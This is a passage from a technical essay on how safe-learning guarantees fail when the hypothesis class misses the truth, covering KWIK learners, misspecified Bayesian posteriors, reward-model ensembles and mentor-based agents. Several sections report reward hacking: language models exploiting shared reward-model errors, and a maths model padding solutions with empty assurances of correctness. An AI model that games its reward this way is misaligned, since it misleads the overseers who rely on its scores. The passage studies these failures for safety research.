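An agent that incurs the cost of each edge it crosses gets some extra information. If it expects an edge to be free and the cost is 1, it discovers the mismatch, but only after incurring the cost. If it overestimates an edge's cost, it may avoid that edge forever. When the costs are a person's ratings, the agent learns nothing in either case unless someone volunteers a rating.

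### When a label exposes the fault

A requested label sometimes eliminates every remaining hypothesis, and Li and colleagues point out that an empty version space means the true function is not in the class. Suppose the class allows only weights of 0, 1 or 2, which gives 27 hypotheses, and the learner meets the edges in a different order. It abstains on [1, 1, 1], observes a cost of 3 and keeps seven hypotheses. It then abstains on [1, 0, 0] with x4 = 0, observes a cost of 0 and keeps only [0, 1, 2] and [0, 2, 1]. These disagree about [0, 0, 1], so it abstains again. The observed cost is 0, which eliminates both hypotheses, so the learner can detect that something is wrong with its class.

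With the same 27 hypotheses, the learner gets no warning if the edges arrive in the order of the table. It ends up with [1, 2, 0], which fits every label it has seen. It detects the error only if a case whose label contradicts all the surviving hypotheses arrives while they still disagree about it.

If the weights can be any real numbers, the order makes no difference. The learner abstains only on a feature vector that is linearly independent of those already seen, and whatever cost is returned for that vector, some choice of weights fits it along with the earlier labels. A requested label can therefore never empty the version space. In the second order, this learner would settle on [0, 3, 0] and remain certain of it. The larger class would have helped if the problem had been a weight of 2.5, but it can't reveal a missing feature.

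### The least wrong coin

A Bayesian learner divides a total weight of 1 among its hypotheses, however badly they all fit. *Which Misspecifications Persist* states that a purely Bayesian agent can never assign positive probability to a process outside its model. When the true process is outside the model, the weight usually goes to the hypotheses that are least wrong.

Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40 per cent of the time or 70 per cent, and initially gives them equal weight. Each tails multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.4 hypothesis by 0.6/0.3, and each heads multiplies them by 0.4/0.7. The log-odds therefore rise by 0.69 with each tails and fall by 0.56 with each heads, an average gain of about 0.067 per toss. After 100 tosses, the expected log-odds are about 6.7, or roughly 800 to 1 in favour of the 0.4 hypothesis. The 0.7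 hypothesis is ahead in about 14 per cent of runs, those with at least 56 heads. After 1,000 tosses, the chance that it is ahead is below 1 in 2,000.

The usual measure of "least wrong" is relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average amount by which the logarithm of an observation's true probability exceeds the logarithm of the probability the hypothesis gives it. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved that, under conditions on the prior and the size of the class, the posterior for random samples concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth.

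This concentration can make a pessimistic agent less safe as it learns. Suppose heads means an accident. At the start, a set of hypotheses with 99 per cent of the posterior weight must include both coins, so the worst case is a 70 per cent chance of an accident, above the true 50 per cent. After 100 tosses with the expected 50 heads, the set contains only the 0.4 coin, so the worst case falls to 40 per cent, below the true risk.

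The proof fails here at the martingale step, even if we track the 0.7 coin in place of the missing truth. The inverse of that coin's weight starts at 2, then falls to 1.57 after heads or rises to 3 after tails. For a fair coin, the average after one flip is 2.29, so the inverse weight is no longer a martingale and Doob's inequality doesn't limit how far the weight can fall.

Bengio and colleagues note that for independent data, their result about the posterior still holds if the theories with the smallest relative entropy replace the missing truth. The harm bound then covers the harm probability under one of those theories, which may be far from the true probability. Relative entropy measures how well a theory predicts everything in the data, and harm may be a tiny part of that. Suppose the true chance of harm is 1 per cent per step. One theory has the correct figure, while another has 0.1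 per cent but predicts the camera images slightly better. Underestimating harm tenfold lowers the second theory's log-probability by only about 0.014 per step. If its advantage on the images is 0.02 per step, it will be ahead by nearly 400 to 1 after 1,000 steps, on average.

### What is left of the mentor's protection

Part of Cohen and Hutter's safety argument holds even when the true environment is outside the class. Suppose every ordinary model has a companion that predicts zero reward after some event E and has a tenth of that model's prior weight. Until E happens, the data can't distinguish a model from its companion, so the companions together keep 1/11 of the total weight. If β is above 10/11, the agent's top set must include at least one companion, and the agent won't cause E by its own action. Cohen and Hutter don't state this result, but it follows from the first three steps of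 their proof.

However, E has to be a set of histories, so the agent's observations and actions must determine whether it has happened. If scalding someone depends on how hot the coffee is and the robot has no thermometer, "the robot scalds someone" is not such an event. The protection therefore doesn't cover harms that the robot's inputs don't record.

The results about matching the mentor depend more on the true environment being in the class. The agent decides whether to ask by estimating how well the mentor's policy would do in its own world models. Suppose the mentor always carries the mug around the laptop because of a hazard the robot can't detect. If the robot is almost certain that the mug never drips, it may value the mentor's route at 0.7 and its own at 0.9. It then has no reason to ask, even though the mentor is right.

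### Posteriors that do not settle

The posterior may also fail to settle on one hypothesis. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a set of hypotheses. This set can have several members, and their weights need not converge.

For example, a learner might assume that a fair coin lands heads with probability either 0.4 or 0.6. Both hypotheses are equally wrong, so a cautious learner ought to keep both. But the log-odds between them depend on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, which is typically about the square root of the number of tosses. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 91 per cent chance that the learner is more than 99 per cent certain of one hypothesis, and chance alone determines which. With enough further tosses, the learner will become just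 as certain of the other. *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection* (2025) derives the same behaviour for a more general comparison of two models.

In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found a more serious failure in experiments where the posterior moved away from the least wrong hypothesis, even though the prior had given it substantial weight. They generated each data point by tossing a fair coin. On heads, x was a random number between −1 and 1, and y was noise around zero. On tails, both were exactly zero. The best prediction is therefore y = 0 everywhere. In one version, the learner could choose polynomials of degree 0 to 50 and wrongly assumed that the noise was equally large at every x.

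With more data, the posterior favoured increasingly complicated models, which predicted y badly. About half the points lay exactly on the correct line, yet the method worked very well when those points were left out. The failure comes from averaging over many models. A mixture of wiggly curves that all pass close to zero at x = 0 and spread out elsewhere can imitate noise that varies with x. This mixture gives the data a higher probability than any single curve with constant noise does, so Bayes' rule gives it more weight, even though it predicts y less well.

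People's ratings could easily have this structure; for example, everyone may give a smashed mug zero while opinions about the other outcomes vary. Grünwald and van Ommen caution that they showed only what can happen in principle, and that how often it happens in real data needs further study. In a variant with one large model, the posterior eventually recovered, but it needed far more data than it would have with a correct model.

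### Missing and extra features

Reward learners face the same problem when their list of features is incomplete. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. The robot uses the orders to estimate what the person wants, then takes the action with the highest estimated reward, even if that means disobeying. With a correct model, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it does better if the person is not perfectly rational.

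In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, a robot that lacked some of the features disobeyed more often than it should have and could get less reward than a robot that always followed orders. A robot with irrelevant extra features was more obedient than one with the correct model, but it still got more reward than the robot that always followed orders. Milli and colleagues concluded that designers should err on the side of too many features.

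They also proposed a test for missing features. Suppose the robot records the features of three actions as [−1, −1], [0, 0] and [1, 1]. If the two weights add up to a positive number, the last action is best, and if they add up to a negative number, the first one is. No weights make the middle action the single best choice, so a person who orders it has either made a mistake or cares about something the robot doesn't record. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how many of them would be the best choice under some weights. If the share is too low, it goes on obeying. A robot with this test earned more reward than one without it when features were missing, and just as much when none were missing.

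The test becomes weaker as the list of features grows. With ten actions and nine features that vary at random, each action is the best one under some choice of weights. A robot that lacks only one of the ten relevant features will therefore pass the test, however much that feature matters.

Developers of language models often train a model to stay close to a reference model, which is similar to falling back on familiar behaviour when the reward is unreliable. This may not make later training safer. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that for reasoning models, more conservative training on a fixed dataset can amplify reward hacking (raising the measured reward without doing the task better) once the model starts learning from its own new answers. The hacking involved answers unlike those the reward models had been trained on.

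### Poor fit as a warning

A common reply is that a learner can notice when its best hypothesis fits badly. Taylor and colleagues thought an ideal learner would notice patterns that none of its hypotheses can model well and flag the affected predictions. In the first coin example, the posterior only compares 0.4 with 0.7, but the learner could also compare 0.4 with the data. A coin with that bias should give about 400 heads in 1,000 tosses. The chance of 500 or more is less than one in 500 million, so a learner that sees that many should conclude that its class is wrong.

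In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) built a check of this kind into a robot arm. The robot assumes that a person chooses movement u with probability proportional to exp(−c·C_θ(u)), where C_θ is the cost of the movement under feature weights θ. If c is zero, the person moves at random, and as c grows, the person's movements get closer to the lowest-cost one. Many methods fix c in advance, but this robot estimates it along with θ. A low c for every θ suggests that none of the robot's hypotheses explains what the person is doing.

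Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's features included the distances from the table and the laptop, but not from the person. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, confidence was correctly low for all weights.

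Changing the starting position made the check fail. Some movements that avoided the person now also avoided the laptop, so the robot became confident that the laptop was what mattered. This is the hidden-feature example with real people. The robot's confidence fell when it considered all 12 demonstrations together, because others passed close to the laptop. The check also raised a false alarm when the robot considered a single demonstration of a feature it already had, distance from the table. Its model predicted that people would lower the cup at once, but they lowered it gradually, so the demonstration looked like a poor fit. All 12 together pointed to the right feature.

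In a further study, people corrected the arm while it was moving. If someone straightened a tilted cup and the robot could represent only height above the table, a standard method changed the weight on height. The new method detected that height explained the correction poorly and changed the weight much less. This significantly reduced unintended learning, but the robot still didn't learn that the cup should be upright. When the robot could represent the relevant feature, the two methods performed about equally well.

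Bobu and colleagues think the biggest limitation is that a wrong class, especially a large one, can still explain the data fairly well. The robot may then mistake the remaining misfit for ordinary human error. They suggest collecting more varied demonstrations, since a wrong hypothesis is less likely to explain all of them. Merker and colleagues' 2026 robot still took its list of features as given.

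A learner can therefore detect a fault from poor fit only if it gets labels on cases where its best hypothesis is wrong and the errors are too large or too regular to pass for noise. In the navigation example, every label fits exactly and no more labels arrive. In the tank parable, brightness and tank type agree on every training photograph. Rare harms cause a different problem. The theory that put the chance of harm at 0.1 per cent predicts an average of one harmful event in 1,000 steps, but about ten will occur. That is good evidence against the theory, but a system that relies on the theory has to cause several harmful events before the evidence is available.

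### Judges that share an error

Modern reward models are neural networks, and nobody can list all the hypotheses that fit their training data. A common substitute is to train an ensemble of a few networks separately on the same data and treat disagreement among them as the warning sign.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three sizes. They pretrained five networks from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each five times. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they diverged on answers that a language model had optimised. On two of the tasks, two reward models pretrained with different seeds ranked different answers first out of 16 candidates more than half the time.

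Ensembles of five reward models helped somewhat. On one summarisation task, the ensemble's choice among sampled summaries beat the original model's summary 90 per cent of the time if the members were pretrained separately, and 87.3 per cent if they shared pretraining. Single reward models averaged 85.3 per cent. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble, the closest equivalent of a pessimistic agent's worst case, generally worked less well than the other ways of combining scores.

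However, every member of the ensemble shared some errors. About 8 per cent of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the language model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length on one task, while on another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the language model's outputs far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

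*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a more encouraging result, that if a learned reward is close to the true one on average over the original model's answers, the gains from optimising it carry over to the true reward. It uses this to derive how quickly averaging more reward models helps. How close the average can get to the true reward depends on how much error the models share.

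Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for this. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean score has variance

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, five judges are as good as about 1.5 independent ones, and 100 are as good as about 1.7. Selecting the highest-scoring answer makes the error worse. Under an assumption that rules out very large errors, the judges' mean score overstates the selected answer's quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, apart from any constant bias on that prompt, where v is the variance of the judges' mean error and K is the number of candidates. If each judge's error has a standard deviation of one point, the bound for five judges rises from 1.8 points with ten candidates to 3.1 points with 1,000. With 100 judges and 1,000 candidates,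 it is still 2.9 points.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Suppose all five judges give an answer 8 points. It may be worth 8, or it may be worth 3 with every judge overrating it by 5. In both cases, the scores are identical and the judges agree completely. Telling the two cases apart requires an external measure of quality or a further assumption. A single stronger judge is not enough, because its own random errors look exactly like an error that all the others share. They recommend comparing two measures with unrelated errors, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

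Experiments in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) show both the problem and the value of an external check. Rentschler and Roberts trained a small language model on grade-school mathematics without giving it the answers. The reward was the probability that an evaluator model would answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent. With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer was correct. An ensemble of four evaluators from different model families smoothed the reward, but accuracy still collapsed.

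Rentschler and Roberts then had the model evaluate itself and showed it the correct answers for a small share of the training questions. Accuracy remained stable with answers for 10 per cent of the questions and declined only slightly with 1 per cent. The answers provided labels on cases where the evaluator might have been confidently wrong, and a KWIK learner never receives such labels. This is easy in mathematics, where correct answers are available. For a learned reward, someone would have to provide them, and the sample would have to include cases where the hidden error matters.

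A KWIK learner could get similar information by requesting labels on a random 1 per cent of the cases it is sure about, but it would then never stop asking questions. If a hidden feature makes it wrong in one in 1,000 of the cases it is sure about, it would go through about 100,000 of them on average before catching its first mistake, and by then it would have made about 100 mistakes.

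## Weaker assumptions and what they cost

A designer who doubts that the hypothesis class contains the truth may still believe that it contains something close. A weighted sum of the coffee robot's features might predict its owner's ratings to within 5 points everywhere without ever being exactly right. Other substitutes for realizability are assumptions about the learner's prior, part of the environment, or similar states. Each keeps some guarantee, but the learner has to ask more questions, accept less accurate answers, or settle for less reward.

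### Classes that are nearly right

Li and colleagues defined KWIK learning for classes that contain the exact truth. In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) relaxed the definition to allow an approximation error. "Agnostic" guarantees are ones that don't assume realizability. Let D be the largest gap, over all inputs, between the truth and the best hypothesis in the class. Realizability holds when D is zero. If D is larger, the learner can't guarantee answers within an arbitrarily small ε of the truth, so the natural target is an error of at most rD + ε, where r is a fixed multiplier.

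For a finite class and labels without noise, the enumeration algorithm needs only small changes:

1. Keep every hypothesis that is within D of every label seen so far.
2. If the surviving hypotheses' answers to x span at most 2D, give the midpoint.
3. Otherwise abstain, observe y, and remove every hypothesis that is more than D away from it.

The best hypothesis always survives because it is never more than D from the truth. The midpoint is within D of the best hypothesis, so every answer the learner gives is within 2D of the truth. If D is 5 points on a 100-point scale, the learner's answers are accurate to within 10 points. When the learner abstains, the survivors' answers span more than 2D, so they can't all be within D of y. Each abstention therefore removes at least one hypothesis, and the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times, as before.

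However, the designers have to know D or an upper bound on it. If they assume 5 and D is actually 8, the algorithm may discard the best hypothesis and then give confident wrong answers. If they assume 50, the learner never asks anything, because no two ratings are more than 100 points apart. A richer hypothesis class can reduce D only so far, because some cases differ only in something the learner doesn't record.

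*Dealing With Misspecification In Fixed-Confidence Linear Top-m Identification* (2021) examines the need for a known bound in a different problem. A learner tries options repeatedly to find the m best, and each option's average reward is a linear function of its features plus an error of at most ε. Once ε passes a threshold, the lower bound on the number of trials is the same as if the features were useless. This threshold is never more than the gap between the best and worst averages. If the linear model is known to be wrong, but not by how much, having it is equivalent to having no model.

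Szita and Szepesvári show that an efficient learner of this relaxed kind still gives an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm. But prediction errors add up along a plan. In the navigation problem, the top route has six edges, so if each edge's predicted cost may be off by 2D, the route's total may be off by 12D. With D = 0.25, that is an error of up to 3, while the total costs of the best and worst routes differ by only 2.

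Szita and Szepesvári also found that learning can be substantially slower, even in simple problems. A construction with linear functions shows how much slower. Each movement is a vector of d features, each equal to 1/√d or −1/√d, so it has length 1. At most d such vectors can be perpendicular, but about e^(d/100) can be nearly perpendicular, with the product x·x′ of every pair between −0.2 and 0.2. Such a collection exists because, when the signs are chosen at random, the chance that a given pair falls outside this range is at most 2e^(−d/50), and there are fewer than e^(d/50)/2 pairs.

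Suppose every movement in this collection costs 0, except possibly one that costs 1. If x′ is the exception, the weights w = x′ predict a cost of 1 for it and between −0.2 and 0.2 for all the others, so some linear function is always within D = 0.2 of the truth. An adversary shows the learner one movement after another, and any answer must be within 0.4, which is 2D, of the true cost. Every label so far has been 0, but the next movement could still cost 1. No answer is within 0.4 of both 0 and 1, so the learner has to abstain.

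With 1,000 features, the learner abstains about 22,000 times, and with 2,000 features, about 485 million times. If it could assume that costs are exactly linear, 1,000 and 2,000 abstentions would be enough. Every cost in the sequence it sees is 0, which a linear function fits perfectly, so the extra abstentions come from allowing for a small error that never occurs.

The learner can also be measured against something other than the truth. *Reliable prediction*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes 100 experts who predict how a person will answer questions, one of whom makes predictions that the others can't systematically improve on. A KWIK learner that uses these experts as its hypotheses is guaranteed to give answers close to the good expert's. If that expert is confidently wrong about a new kind of question, the learner may be too.

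### Random cases and bounded error

Agnostic KWIK learning is hard partly because an adversary may choose every case. In active learning, the cases are usually random draws, and the learner picks which ones a person should label. Under realizability, picking cases this way can save many labels. For example, a learner could find the cut-off among 1,024 candidates in ten questions.

Misspecification can remove active learning's saving in labels. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning Through Abstention*, point out that if the true rule is outside the class, even with every label correct, getting within ε of the best error rate in the class can take on the order of 1/ε² labels, about as many as labelling random cases would take. For an ε of 1 per cent, that is 10,000 labels, ignoring constant factors.

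They recover the saving by letting the learner abstain at a cost slightly below that of a random guess, but their algorithm has to maintain a version space, which is seldom practical. Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, give an efficient alternative. Their learner keeps every function whose squared error on the labels is close to the lowest. Each function estimates the probability that a case's label is positive, so together they give a range for that probability. Suppose abstaining counts as 0.45 of a mistake:

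| Range of estimates | What the learner does |
|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.90 | predicts a positive label |
| 0.47 to 0.52 | abstains without asking for a label |
| 0.30 to 0.70 | asks for a label |

Unlike in KWIK learning, a learner that abstains here doesn't receive the label for that case, which can go to a human expert. The number of labels the learner needs grows only as a power of log(1/ε).

Giving up on some cases also keeps a learner from wasting labels, which matters for unsettled concepts. If people's answers to a question are split evenly, more labels will not reveal a right answer, but a learner that asks about every uncertain case may use its whole budget on such questions. Zhu and Nowak prove that for any sufficiently large budget of B labels, there is a problem on which every learner of that kind still has an excess error of order 1/B, while theirs reaches the target ε.

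Their main theorem assumes that one function in the class gives the true probabilities. An extension, also in Zhu's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2023), allows the best function to be off by up to κ. It gives a guarantee only when κ ≤ ε, because κ adds directly to the classifier's error. To aim for an excess error of about 1 per cent, the designers therefore need a class whose best function is accurate to within one percentage point, and more labels can't make up for a worse class. The cases must also keep coming from the same distribution, but an agent that chooses its own movements will usually change it.

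*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* addresses agents that act on what they learn. Its method repeatedly collects data and refits the model, and it finds a near-optimal policy even when the real system is outside the model class. This requires some model in the class to have low training error and a good exploration distribution, which covers the kinds of situation a good policy would reach. A mentor could supply such data. But a model with low average error may still be badly wrong about one situation in 1,000, and an error in that situation could injure someone.

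### A grain of truth

Bayesian guarantees depend on how much prior weight the truth has, so another approach is to assume a minimum amount. Jessica Taylor's version of this condition compares two priors. P is the distribution that the true function really comes from, and Q is the learner's own prior. The condition is that, for some constant k,

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every function f.

If L(f) is the learner's loss when f is true, and losses are never negative, then

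E_P[L] = Σ P(f)L(f) ≤ Σ k·Q(f)L(f) = k·E_Q[L].

The learner's expected loss under the true prior is therefore at most k times its expected loss under its own. Here is an example with three functions:

| True function | P | Q | P/Q | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0 |

The largest ratio is 5, so k = 5. The learner assigns C by far the highest probability and calculates an expected loss of 0.004. The bound limits its expected loss under P to at most 0.02, and the actual value is 0.019.

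This condition relaxes the assumption that the learner has the right prior, but it doesn't relax realizability. If Q assigns zero probability to a function that has positive probability under P, no finite k satisfies the condition. A weaker bound still holds when such functions are unlikely. If they have a total probability of 1 per cent under P, and no loss exceeds B, the expected loss is at most k·E_Q[L] + 0.01·B. In the example, with B = 1, this bound is 0.03. The learner can't reduce the second term by being more cautious under its own prior.

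The constant k can also be very large. Suppose Q halves a function's weight for each extra bit in its description, and the intended concept takes 100 more bits to describe in the learner's language than in the language that P reflects. Then k may be about 2^100, or 10^30. To keep the expected loss under P below 1 per cent, the learner would need an expected loss under Q of less than 10^−32.

The phrase "grain of truth" comes from game theory, where it means that a player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use. This is hard to ensure, because the others may base their strategies on what the player will do. Suppose a learner predicts whether an opponent will show heads or tails by taking a weighted vote over a class of deterministic strategies. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so if the opponent's strategy has a prior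 weight of 1/1,024, the learner can make at most ten mistakes. But an opponent that works out the learner's prediction and does the opposite makes the learner wrong every time, so that opponent's strategy can't be in the class. Adding it would change the learner, and a different opponent could defeat the new learner in the same way.

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein solved this problem in theory in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). They constructed a class that contains every computable strategy and the optimal strategies of Bayesian players whose priors cover the class. The construction uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how programs behave, including programs that consult the oracle. It may answer at random in borderline cases, which prevents the contradiction in the heads-or-tails game.

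They also proved that players who use Thompson sampling come to play close to a Nash equilibrium, so no player can gain much by changing strategy alone. Thompson sampling means drawing a hypothesis from the posterior and acting for a time as if it were true. Programs can approximate a reflective oracle but can't compute one exactly. The theorem doesn't guarantee that learning is safe, since a player may do something irreversible while acting on a false hypothesis.

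### Every environment a program can describe

A designer could also make the class large enough that it almost certainly contains the true environment. One such class contains all lower semicomputable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a program can approximate with estimates that rise towards the correct value and never exceed it. This includes every environment that a program can simulate. The true environment is outside the class only if the world's behaviour is uncomputable in a way that affects what the agent observes.

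A huge hypothesis class can add little to prediction loss. If the true hypothesis has prior weight w, the weighted average of all the hypotheses gives any sequence of observations at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. A learner that predicts with this average therefore has a total logarithmic loss at most ln(1/w) greater than that of the true hypothesis. If describing the environment takes 1,000 bits and w is 2^−1000, this bound is about 693, which averages less than 0.001 per observation over a million observations.

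Cohen and Hutter's safety bound is much more sensitive to prior weight than total prediction loss is. Each extra bit in the description of the relevant model adds only 0.69 to that loss but halves the margin 1 − β that the pessimistic agent can use.

Nobody can compute the posterior for this class. One could run all programs in parallel and add a program's weight to a total whenever its output matched the data. The total would rise towards the right value, but there is no general way to know how much further it will rise, since a program that has printed nothing so far may still print the correct sequence. The posterior is a ratio of two such totals, so an estimate could be too high or too low by an unknown amount. Limiting the programs' length and running time makes the calculation finite, but there are still about 10^30 programs of up to 100 bits, and the true environment may exceed the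 limits.

A further objection is that an agent is part of the world it has to model. A computer with n bits of memory has 2^n possible states. The computer and a light switch together have 2^(n+1), so the memory can't have a separate state for each combination. A short program might describe the laws of physics, but the agent could get exact predictions only by running it on a small part of the world's resources. The world also contains people and machines that respond to the agent's predictions, like the opponent in the heads-or-tails game.

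One reply is that the agent needs to predict only its own observations and rewards. That is a smaller task, but the exact probabilities may still depend on many things the agent can't simulate, such as other people's decisions. A hypothesis that left those probabilities unspecified would avoid this problem.

### Hypotheses about part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to allow hypotheses of this kind. In its simplest version, each hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that any mixture of two members is also in the set. The hypothesis is true if the set contains the actual distribution.

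"The mug drips on at most 2 per cent of trips over the laptop" is a hypothesis of this type. It places no restriction on the weather or the owner's telephone calls, which can be arbitrarily complicated. The agent judges a policy by its worst expected result over the whole set. Cohen and Hutter's agent also takes a worst case, but over several complete models of the environment.

Suppose one hypothesis guarantees an average reward of at least 0.8 for fast movements, and another guarantees at least 0.6 for slow ones. Neither restricts the reward at the other speed. A simple learner moves fast first because that guarantee is higher. If many trials clearly show an average of only 0.7, the learner rejects the first hypothesis and switches to slow movements, which earn an average of at least 0.6 if the second hypothesis is true.

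The learner may have given up 0.1 per movement by moving slowly, but it has no regret for this, because regret in this theory is the shortfall from the reward that the true hypothesis guarantees, which is 0.6. This standard is weaker than doing as well as possible in the actual environment. A stronger standard would be hard to justify, because neither surviving evidence nor the second hypothesis guarantees that fast movements will keep earning 0.7.

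Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) gives a general theory of regret for repeated decisions of this kind. Each hypothesis assigns a set of distributions to every decision. In each round, the outcome may come from any distribution in the set that the true hypothesis assigns to the learner's decision, and which distribution is used can depend on everything the learner has done. The upper and lower bounds on regret don't match, but they are close enough to determine which hypothesis classes allow regret to grow more slowly than T raised to some power below 1, where T is the number of rounds. Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to linear rewards and to reinforcement learning with a finite table of states, and improve on earlier bounds in both cases. They don't address how much computation the learner would need.

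The learner still needs a weaker form of realizability, because one of the sets must contain the actual distribution in every round. If the mug drips on 5 per cent of trips but the rate is 2 per cent or less under every hypothesis in the class, the class is misspecified. Adding the set of all distributions would make at least one hypothesis true, but that hypothesis would provide no guarantee. The learner in the example is also pessimistic only within each hypothesis. It tests the most generous guarantee by acting on it, which could be fatal if the guarantee is false.

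### Familiar states and a mentor

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the danger with a choice between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing shows the agent which is which. Their solution combines a mentor with an assumption called local generalization. Let s and s′ be states described by n numbers, π^m the mentor's policy, and μ(s, a) the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action a in state s. The assumption is that, for some constant L,

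|μ(s, π^m(s)) − μ(s, π^m(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖.

If the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar state, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between the states. For example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, the assumption may fail when states are described by size alone.

The agent starts with a class Π of policies that the mentor might be following. In a simple version with two possible actions, it does the following at each step:

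1. It chooses a proposed action by a weighted random vote of the policies in Π.
2. It checks whether the mentor chose the same action in a sufficiently similar state, at most ε away, when the agent asked about that state because it was unfamiliar.
3. If so, it takes the proposed action. If not, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor does, and remembers the state and the action.
4. With a small fixed probability, it also observes the mentor's choice to update the policies' weights, even if the state is familiar.

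The random questions in the last step are a form of the audit that an ordinary KWIK learner lacks.

Plaut and colleagues prove that the number of questions grows no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps. The agent's total shortfall in reward relative to the mentor has the same growth rate, apart from a logarithmic factor. Both therefore become a vanishing share of T, although the agent never gets a second chance after a mistake. But the exponent is close to 1 unless n is small. Ignoring constant factors, the growth term is the following share of all steps:

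| Numbers describing a state | Exponent | Share of 1 million steps | Share of 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 7/8 | 18% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 201/202 | 93% | 90% |

The proof first shows that the agent adds at most L·ε·R total risk compared with the mentor, where R bounds the expected number of steps on which the proposed action differs from the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues then show that the reward shortfall is at most about T times a bound on this added risk, because an agent that ends up in a worse state can lose at most one unit of reward per step.

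Realizability keeps R small. Π must contain the mentor's policy, so that this policy never loses weight relative to the others when the agent observes the mentor. Π must also be simple enough to learn, and for many classes the states must include some randomness. If every policy in Π instead differs from the mentor's on at least 1 per cent of the states the agent meets, R is at least 0.01T. With three numbers per state and a million steps, Plaut and colleagues' choice of ε is about 0.03, and the bound on the added risk is at least 316L, which guarantees nothing unless L is very small.

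Some protection remains even then, because the agent takes a proposed action only if the mentor chose it in a state at most ε away, whatever Π contains. By local generalization, each step therefore adds at most Lε to the risk. With L = 1, that is still up to 3 per cent per step. A much smaller ε would reduce this risk, but almost every state would then be unfamiliar, so the agent would have to ask nearly all the time.

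Neither local generalization nor a simple policy class is enough alone. In their earlier paper, Plaut and colleagues proved that with local generalization but no restriction on the mentor's policy, any agent that asks at a vanishing rate is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The 2025 paper also cites a result that a simple policy class doesn't make catastrophe avoidable without local generalization.

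Even with both assumptions, the guarantee may take a very long time to become useful. If each state is described by three numbers and all the constants in the bound are set to 1, the total added risk falls below 10 per cent only in runs longer than 10^21 steps. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with recorded examples could improve the bounds, since the agent would not have to learn everything by asking.

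The agent also has to measure distances between states perfectly and observe everything relevant about them. If two mugs differ only in temperature and the agent doesn't observe temperature, it measures the distance between them as zero. Local generalization then fails for every value of L if an action is safe with one mug and dangerous with the other.

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning (2019) also uses a mentor to avoid irreversible mistakes, but its realizability assumption is about the agent's model of the environment. As Plaut and colleagues describe it, the agent computes a posterior over a finite number of hypotheses, and the world has a finite number of states. The regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states, and 20 yes-or-no features can produce more than a million states. Plaut and colleagues' bound doesn't depend on the number of states, which can be infinite,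 but it depends heavily on the number of dimensions.

In return, Kosoy's agent can do better than its mentor, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent will do nearly as well as its mentor. The average regret of Kosoy's agent relative to the best possible policy goes to zero as the agent gives more weight to the distant future, if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance, possibly a small one, of taking the best action. If the mentor takes the best action 1 per cent of the time in some state, an observer would need to watch about 460 choices there to have a 99 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

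A class of policies that contains the mentor's policy may be easier to write down than a class of environments that contains the true one. A doctor's rules for deciding when to operate are much simpler than the biology of the patients. But the doctor may make an exception for one patient in 10,000, and a policy class simple enough to learn could easily leave that exception out.

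## Carrying a concept into a new world model

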